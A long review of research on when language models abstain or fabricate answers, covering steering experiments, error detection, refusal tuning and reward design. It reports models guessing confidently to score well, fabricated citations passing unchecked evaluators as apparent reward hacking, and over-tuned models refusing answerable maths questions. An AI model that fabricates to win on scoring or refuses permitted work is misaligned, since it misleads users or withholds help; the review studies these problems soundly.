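A model may abstain because it lacks the knowledge, because the question is ambiguous or because the request is harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these reasons in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. For missing knowledge, they took real questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and replaced the entity with a fictional one of the same type. They used 64 pairs for each reason and defined a direction as the difference between the average activations on the two sides of the pairs, scaled to length 1.

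In Qwen3-4B, steering worked best in the middle layers at a strength of 16. Adding a direction made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about fictional entities, but it also made the model decline questions it could answer. Abstention on harmful requests could not increase because the model already declined all of them. Subtracting a direction reduced abstention in all three categories. Random directions had no clear effect.

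Without steering, Qwen3-4B correctly said that a fictional baseball team wasn't a recognised team. After the researchers subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, the model put the team in a league and gave 15 June 2023 as the date of the team's last no-hitter.

The missing-knowledge and harmful-request directions also overlap slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with roughly 0 for a random direction. Subtracting the harmful-request direction led the model to invent an actress for a fictional film character. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore make it fabricate more, though Itai and colleagues tested steering, not training.

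### Models that answer by default

Abstention by default may result from how Anthropic trained Claude, because other models behave differently. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147. All 147 concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events mention a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, the model was wrong 102 times out of 153 and never abstained. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that a recent date makes it abstain. Llama 3.2 3B was far more cautious, abstaining on 97.5% of the recent-event questions it failed to answer correctly.

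A model can also have a recognition signal without using it to abstain. Brzezinka (2026, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 Polish people and places and 240 invented names. In every family, a simple classifier could tell the real names from the invented ones using activations from before the answer began. Only one model, Gemma-4-12B, abstained without steering.

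In that model, steering one way along a familiarity direction at a single layer raised abstention on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered it on unknown entities from 73% to 0%. The earlier Gemma results were much weaker evidence that a familiarity signal can make a model answer. But this experiment still tests what steering can do, so Che and Li's objection may apply here too.

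Kazei's steering results help separate the decision to abstain from the content of the answer. Kazei used a linear classifier to find a direction that distinguished upcoming abstentions from upcoming wrong answers, then added or subtracted that direction once, at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with 30 questions in each group. Steering strength is relative to the size of the activations.

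| Original answer | Result measured | Away from abstention, 1.2× | No steering | Towards abstention, 0.9× | Towards abstention, 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like an abstention | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Abstains in the full answer | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Abstained | Abstains in the full answer | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstained | Gives a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
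| Correct | Gives the correct answer | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

When Kazei pushed the model towards abstention, nearly all the wrong answers began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% of them ended in abstention, and the rest still gave an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. The direction therefore seems to control how the answer begins, and the model then continues from that opening as it would from any other.

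Pushing the model away from abstention rarely changed a correct answer and turned most abstentions into wrong answers. So abstention hadn't been blocking facts that the model could otherwise recall.

These percentages are rough because each group had only 30 questions, and the effect differs between models. In Gemma 2 2B, the push turned 87% of wrong answers into abstentions, but only when it was many times larger than the activations. At more ordinary sizes, it turned 30% to 40% into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama 3.2 3B gave too few wrong answers for a clear test.

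If the first few words matter this much, a coding assistant that opens its answer with `pip install` has little chance of abstaining.

### Which name the model gives

The probability of a fabricated name on any run has two parts:

*P*(name) = *P*(the model answers) × *P*(name | the model answers)

Entity recognition mainly affects whether a model answers, but that alone can greatly change how often a name recurs. Suppose that a model answers half the time and gives the same wrong name in 90% of its answers. The name then has a 45% chance of appearing in any one run and about a 0.03% chance of appearing in all of ten runs. If a familiar company name in the question makes the model answer every time, those chances rise to 90% and about 35%, even though the model's preferred name hasn't changed.

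The steering experiments give little reason to think the recognition signal supplies the name. Subtracting the same missing-knowledge direction from Qwen3-4B produced a date for the baseball question and a person's name for a question about a newspaper's editor. The details must have come from the question and whatever the model associates with it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest much the same for the question about Karpathy, who is known for work on deep learning, since Claude answered with a famous deep learning paper. But they traced only why Claude answered, not why it chose that paper over other famous ones in the field.

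The two parts may not be fully independent. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature reduces attention to the name in the question. If the model answers anyway, its answer may depend less on that name and more on what usually follows such a question. The model could then give the same generic guess for many unfamiliar companies.

Researchers could test this by asking Gemma 2 2B for the packages of made-up companies, 100 times each, with the feature set to several values from its normal range. They would discard the abstentions and compare how often each name appears in the remaining answers at each value. If the proportions stayed the same, the feature would affect only whether the model answers. A shift towards names that would suit any company would mean the feature also affects which name the model gives.

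These experiments also test only whether a model recognizes a name in the user's question, whereas a fabricated package name first appears in the model's own answer. Researchers could check whether the unknown-entity feature activates on the last token of a name the model has just written. If it did, software could flag the name before anyone installed the package, although it would probably also flag many real but little-known packages.

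## Telling a false association from missing knowledge

A language model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may write "Chicago", which often appears alongside his name, instead of "Honolulu". For Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, it may write "Portland". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls "Chicago" an associated hallucination, a false answer that depends on a learned association with the subject, and "Portland" an unassociated hallucination, which depends little on anything the model has learned about the subject.

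Entity recognition could help a model abstain from answering questions about Johnston, but it helps much less with Obama, because the model recognises him and still gets the city wrong.

### Sorting the errors

Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata to write 12,293 unfinished sentences, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed them, always taking the most probable token. The researchers then ran the sentences again but blocked attention to the person's name, so that the end of the sentence could no longer draw on it. They measured how much the next-token distribution changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

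JS(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*), where *H*(*P*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

*P* is the distribution with the name visible, and *Q* is the distribution with it blocked. *H* is the entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With only two possible answers, the divergence is 0.53 if blocking the name lowers the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.1, but only 0.01 if the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

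An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers.

| Answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Under this strict cut-off, an error has to depend on the name more than a typical correct answer does, so the unassociated group probably includes many errors that depend on it moderately. An answer can also depend on a name without the model knowing anything about the person. A surname can indicate a language or nationality, so a model could use it to guess a likely first name for a stranger's father, and that guess would also change when the name was blocked.

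Associated errors made up about 29% of LLaMA's errors about well-known people, compared with 1% of its errors about obscure people. For the people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, 34% of its answers were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors, and the other 52% were correct. For those with the fewest views, 94% were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors.

Associated errors also look like correct answers inside the model. When the researchers disturbed the activations at the name or at the end of the sentence, associated errors and correct answers both changed a lot and in the same layers, while unassociated errors changed much less. Blocking attention layer by layer gave the same pattern, but that is weak evidence because the researchers had already used blocked attention to sort the errors.

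### Detection and refusal tuning

Cheang and colleagues tested five ways of detecting errors. Three were small classifiers trained on the model's activations or attention, one used the probability of the answer, and one used the popularity of the person. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen error a stronger warning than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

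For LLaMA, the five methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated errors and between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones. Mistral's results were similar (0.81 to 0.92, and 0.46 to 0.63). The answer's probability, the easiest signal to obtain, did no better than guessing on associated errors in either model.

The researchers conclude that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The activations do carry some information about truth, since a score of 0.69 is clearly better than chance, but that score is too low to rely on.

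They then tried refusal tuning, which is further training on examples that pair questions the model gets wrong with a refusal. One version of LLaMA was trained on 1,000 unassociated errors, each replaced with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left as they were. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The tuned model was therefore no more likely to refuse a question that had produced an associated error than one it had answered correctly, so the 28% looks like general caution rather than partial success.

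When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues suggest that unassociated errors have similar activations, which give the model a common pattern to learn, whereas the activations for associated errors vary by subject and overlap with those for correct answers.

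If the first version's refusal rates held for all 12,293 sentences, the share of correct answers among those it still gave would rise from 29% to 51%. Associated errors would go from 16% of its errors to 43% of those that remained. Refusal tuning could thus make a model's answers much more accurate, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be the kind that is hardest to detect.

### Which errors should recur

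Cheang and colleagues found that the model put most of its probability on a few tokens for correct answers and associated errors, but spread it over many possible answers for unassociated errors. They didn't study recurrence, but their results suggest that repeated runs would return the same associated error again and again, while unassociated errors would vary.

A small test in the same study supports this. The researchers sampled five answers per sentence at a temperature of 0.7 and used the agreement among them to detect errors. In both models, this method scored 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. The second score would be 0.5 if associated errors were as repeatable as correct answers, so associated errors seem slightly less repeatable.

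The study tested facts about real people, so applying this to package names or citations is an inference. A question about someone's parent or birth date always has a correct answer, while the package a user asks for may not exist. The models also only completed bare sentences and hadn't learned to hold a conversation or to abstain.

Unassociated errors may also recur, but across different people. LLaMA's activations at the end of the sentence were more alike from person to person when the error was unassociated (an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the other answers). If the model chooses from nearly the same set of names for every unfamiliar person, its answer for any one person will vary from run to run, but common names will keep appearing. The surname "Smith" in one small model's references may be an example.

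### Checks that compare several answers

Many detectors ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Agrawal and colleagues did this with the authors of invented references. The best-known general version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Then they calculated the entropy of the groups:

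SE = −Σ*c* *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of the ten answers that fall in group *c*. For package names, each group would be one exact name, because names that differ by a single character can be different packages. Suppose someone sends any question scoring above 0.5 for a manual check.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same fabricated name ten times | 0 | Passes |
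| One fabricated name nine times, another once | 0.47 | Passes |
| The correct name seven times, a wrong one three times | 0.88 | Manual check |
| Ten different fabricated names | 3.32 | Manual check |

The check passes a fabricated name that recurs every time and blocks a name that is usually correct. A stricter cut-off can't fix this, because a fabricated name repeated ten times scores zero, the lowest possible score, and so does a correct one. The check would have missed the fabricated names that recurred in all ten of Spracklen and colleagues' reruns.

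Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, and they state that it doesn't cover answers that are consistently wrong. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, better than the alternatives they tried, so arbitrary errors must have been common in those models.

Consistent errors are common too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. As models grew larger, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on those that didn't. The low scores follow almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors with no disagreement between samples.

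A classifier trained on the model's activations still scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on the consistent errors, considerably better than Cheang and colleagues' best score on associated errors. The two groups of researchers sorted errors differently and used different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but activations may contain more information about truth than Cheang and colleagues suggest.

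Tan and colleagues also found that consistent errors are mostly specific to one model. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a classifier that read a second model's activations raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. For package names, a second model should likewise help detect most fabrications, but not the 104 that all five of Churilov's models produced.

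Newer models have the same problem. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. All ten answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, depending on the set. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62.

Some of that agreement probably came from how the researchers grouped the answers. The 99% was for summaries of financial texts with easily confused entities, and answers were grouped together if their embeddings were similar enough. On those summaries, a measure that kept the finer differences between answers scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4, while semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the answers must have differed in ways the grouping hid. Exact matching avoids this problem for identifiers, but there is no difference to find when the model writes the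 same name every time.

The probabilities of individual tokens can help, since a model may write the same name ten times and still be unsure at one step. But across the seven sets, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations with a single group looked more certain than the median correct answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure. For package names, this might make slopsquatting harder even if it didn't reduce the rate of fabrication.

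### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

A model may also give a wrong answer even when its activations contain evidence for the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, testing eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA. For each question a model got wrong, they tried to decode the first token of the correct answer from the model's middle layers. They compared the token with up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities, and counted it as readable if it scored higher than those.

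The result depends on which of the three decoders is used. The simplest one, which applies the model's own final step to earlier layers, found the correct token in 23% to 42% of failures. A trained classifier found it in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control classifier trained on random labels. All three decoders agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

The researchers then edited the model's final activations to give the correct token as much support as correct answers typically get. This made it the model's top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. The edit requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct errors. It also shows little about how close the model was to being right, because the same edit could promote many wrong answers. Failures with a readable answer were, if anything, slightly harder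 to repair than the rest.

The edit produced a correct full answer in only 31% to 38% of failures, though it corrected the first token in far more. This is a serious limitation for identifiers. `huggingface_hub` and `huggingface-cli` both begin with "huggingface", so promoting the first token would not separate them. A useful version of the test would have to start where the two names diverge.

Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final activations over all the questions and found that this average state already favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures. This bias was related to how common each token is in ordinary text. But when they removed the direction most closely linked to frequency, the correct token won in no more than 5.4% of failures, so frequency alone explains little. This is consistent with the lure account, although they didn't measure associations.

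They also found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". Copying activations from the correct run into the last quarter of the failed run's layers restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Activations from a different question did so in at most 12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs, but the results are a good reason to try several wordings before concluding that a model doesn't know a name.

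### Buttons that don't exist

The errors so far involve facts the model has to recall. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an error that occurred even though every valid answer was in the prompt. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. At each step, they gave the model a list of available actions and told it to choose only from that list. Of the 2,071 actions it produced, 32.6% weren't on the list.

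The model often invented the same few elements. On the car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link. Across sites, the later layers tended to converge on generic labels such as "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". These are common on real websites, so the model seems to have supplied what such a page usually has. This resembles a naming rule or a constant guess more than an association with a particular site.

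A classifier could predict these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model wrote anything. Steering along the classifier's direction corrected 85% of them and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. But steering worked much less well when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON (a structured data format). The direction must have depended partly on the prompt's layout, so anyone who trains a detector on one coding assistant's prompts should retest it whenever the prompts change.

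Models in the word-list experiments rejected nearly every lure when they could read the list, but the web agent made errors even with a list available. One likely reason is that those models only had to say whether a given word was present, while the agent has to produce the label itself after writing a sentence about its plan. Once it has written that it will search for a car, "Search" is a very natural next word.

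### Comparing the two accounts

The lure account concerns which name the model gives, and the entity-recognition account concerns whether it gives one at all. A strong lure doesn't produce a false name if the model abstains, and a model that answers when it should abstain could still give a different name each time.

An associated error occurs when the model answers without knowing the answer and an association supplies a false one. The model is more likely to answer when the subject is famous, and a famous subject also has more associations that can mislead it. This would explain why associated errors were so much more common for well-known people. It also makes the two accounts hard to separate with ordinary data, because familiar subjects nearly always have more associations.

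In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used invented data to separate false associations from missing knowledge. They made up 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on some of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability *ρ*, and otherwise the attribute was random. They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people they had never seen, then tested the models on other unseen people with similar names.

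As *ρ* rose, strengthening the link between surname and attribute, the models abstained less often, even though all the people in that test were equally unknown to them. This held at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The surnames were familiar, but they were equally familiar when *ρ* was zero, so familiarity can't explain the difference. A strong association can evidently affect whether a model answers as well as what it says, so the accounts overlap more than they first appear to.

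The same researchers looked for a similar pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models. They asked each question ten times and measured how often the things named in the question and in the most common answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often they appeared together, the larger the share of the ten runs that gave that answer. This is the closest existing test of the lure account's main prediction about recurrence, though it used facts rather than identifiers. Correct answers also tend to recur and to appear in the same articles as the things named in the question, so the relationship needs testing on wrong answers alone.

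For package names, researchers could ask for the packages of real and made-up companies, and in half of the prompts mention a command name that could be mistaken for the package name. They would record how often the model abstained and, when it answered, how often it gave the command name. If one account explains whether the model answers and the other explains which name it gives, a familiar company should mainly reduce abstention, and mentioning the command should mainly make answers more likely to contain its name. If mentioning the command also reduced abstention, that would match the surname experiment.

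### Diagnosing a recurring name

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors by whether the model knows the correct answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. They counted an answer as known if the model got it right in all six attempts, then changed the prompt in harmless ways. With the changed prompts, models answered 4% to 14% of the questions they knew incorrectly, depending on the model and the questions. For instance, when the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to be truthful, it changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Steering towards truthful answers corrected 13% to 21% of these errors, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

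When a model fabricates an identifier, there may be no correct one it could have learned, so it is more practical to test whether the model recognises the subject of the request, such as the company or the author.

| | The same name keeps returning | The name varies |
|---|---|---|
| Subject recognised | Probably an associative lure, a copied mistake or a better-known fact displacing the right one. Search older text for the name, and ask for the correct name in other wordings. | The model knows the subject but not this detail. Sampling several answers should reveal the problem. |
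| Subject not recognised | Probably a naming rule or a constant guess. Swap in a made-up subject and see whether the same kind of name returns. | Probably missing knowledge. Sampling should reveal the problem, and refusal tuning has the best chance of working. |

Someone without access to the model's activations could test recognition by asking the model for several well-documented facts about the subject and requiring at least two correct answers, as Ferrando and colleagues did. A test of stability should use several wordings of the question and the same temperature that users will have. Ten identical answers in ten runs are good evidence of stability, because a name that the model gives less than 74% of the time would appear in all ten runs less than 5% of the time.

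The table is meant to help choose the next test. It is not a proven classification, and many cases will fall between the boxes. `huggingface-cli` probably belongs in the top left, because models have learned about Hugging Face and kept giving the same wrong package. Most false citations seem to belong on the right, since their titles usually change between runs. A single citation can also fall on both sides if the same prominent author appears in every run but the title never repeats, so it is better to place each field separately.

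## Training a model to abstain

Refusal tuning taught a model to decline many questions about unfamiliar people, but it worked badly when the model recognised the person and got a detail wrong. Other methods also train models to abstain, and they differ in how they score wrong answers and how they determine what the model doesn't know. Both choices matter when a model repeatedly produces the same fabricated name.

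### What a wrong answer costs

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

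This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering is better than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

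Plain accuracy is the same rule with *t* = 0. A wrong answer then loses no points, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when it doesn't know, its accuracy is 60%. If it guesses, it gets about 4 more right, and its accuracy rises to about 64%. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, guessing would lower its score from 60 to about 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

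Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Such scoring can favour a model that guesses over one that abstains. In their 2026 paper, they report that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. When the prompts stated the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

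The penalty also applies only if someone notices the error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a fabricated citation looks just as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it. That evaluator will give the fabrication full credit, however large the official penalty is.

### Labelling questions by what the model knows

The most direct way to teach abstention is to find the questions a model can't answer and train it on examples where it admits this. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

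The R-Tuning experiments used early models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On questions about invented concepts, LLaMA-7B refused 99% of the time after R-Tuning, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. But every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

A later test suggests this is a real danger. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model with their own version of R-Tuning, which replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the model had failed to find it in 256 attempts. On school maths problems, which weren't part of the training, the model then abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before the training.

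The original R-Tuning study also tested a version that sorts the questions without using correct answers. It asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This version generally worked a little better than the first, but, like semantic entropy, it cannot distinguish a recurring fabrication from knowledge, so it would put the question in the "I am sure" group.

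When a model is trained to abstain, the "I don't know" labels have to match what that particular model doesn't know. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* tested this by sampling 12 answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B and treating questions with many wrong answers as unfamiliar. The researchers trained one version of the model to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and a second version with just as many "I don't know" labels that were not matched to those questions. The first version abstained more as new questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

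### Teaching the missing names instead

Teaching the model the right package name instead of having it abstain can fix that one name, but *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that such training can also cause errors elsewhere.

They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Each fact got 170 attempts, spread over ten prompts with different examples, and counted as unknown if the model never got it right. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it did worse on questions outside the training set. A simple formula fitted the accuracy on those questions well:

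accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If the set is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The measured accuracy for this mixture was a bit higher but fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end.

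The harm also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the possible explanation that names learned this way become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A newly taught package name might therefore start to appear in answers where it doesn't belong.

Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also helped. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. By the scoring rule, that trade is worthwhile at any threshold above about 0.16. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only short answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to coding assistants.

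### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of what the model knows. The model writes several answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule with *t* = 0.5. Their training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

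*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, and *A*ᵢ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, training favours the abstentions. If a developer scores abstentions as errors too, all the rewards in that group are equal, and the model learns nothing from it. In groups that include a right answer, abstentions still score lower than that answer, so the model gradually stops abstaining.

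The table shows what this did to Llama 3.1 8B without a search tool, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The first three columns are percentages of all questions. The last two are scores in points per 100 questions, calculated from those percentages using the scoring rule.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −21.0 | −127.2 |
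| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | −50.4 | −200.8 |
| R-Tuning, their version | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | −13.6 | −80.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | −26.6 | −153.2 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 | −30.5 |

The model with the highest accuracy here never abstains and is wrong almost two-thirds of the time. TruthRL abstained about as often as R-Tuning but gave many more right answers, so it must have been better at choosing when to abstain. But only 60% of the answers it gave were right, so at *t* = 0.75 it would score lower than a model that answered nothing.

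Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability *q* of being right earns 2*q* − 1 on average. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model should answer only when *q* is above 0.75. If abstaining earns −0.5, it should answer whenever *q* is above 0.25. Wei and colleagues trained a version with each of these rewards, this time with search results in the prompt. On the questions they answered, the versions with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 were right about 68%, 74% and 76% of the time.

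Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they compared the versions using the score that this reward is designed to maximise. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the version that earned 0.5 for abstaining scores slightly higher, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the version that earned 0. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a false package name can do a lot of harm if it leads someone to install malware.

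### One model for several thresholds

Training a separate model for every threshold would be impractical. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a first attempt to train a single model instead, with a random threshold for each question and the scoring rule in the prompt. The attempt failed because the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold.

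He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the problem to the division by the standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's answers are wrong and half are abstentions. At a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so *A* is −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions. At a threshold of 0.9, the reward for a wrong answer is −9, but the mean and the standard deviation also grow ninefold, so *A* is still −1 and +1. The training signal is therefore the same whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together preserve the difference, and those were rare.

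He and colleagues removed the division, which makes *A* ±0.5 in the first case and ±4.5 in the second. Because very large penalties can destabilise training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't affect when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because all three rewards shrink in the same proportion.

When the target accuracy was raised from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which was still short of the 90% target. These figures are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

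Other work also finds that training a model to abstain needs careful adjustment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can considerably reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models kept their general abilities when they learned first to refuse questions they couldn't answer and then to refuse harmful requests. Models trained in the reverse order lost a substantial part of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly.

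### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog. Others rest on a false premise, the category closest to asking for a package that doesn't exist.

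Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse, by an average of 24% in two models. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Letting them reason for longer generally made abstention even worse, although it improved their accuracy on questions with answers.

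The scoring rule is a likely explanation, because reasoning training usually rewards a right final answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a series of models released after each stage of training and found that the stage with this kind of reward reduced abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution without stating this in their answers. However, the comparison with earlier versions covers only two reasoning models, and all the models date from 2025 or before.

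Newer benchmarks count wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. That score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the benchmark in April 2026, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten questions beyond its knowledge. These figures are second-hand, but they show that a model can set an accuracy record and still rarely abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

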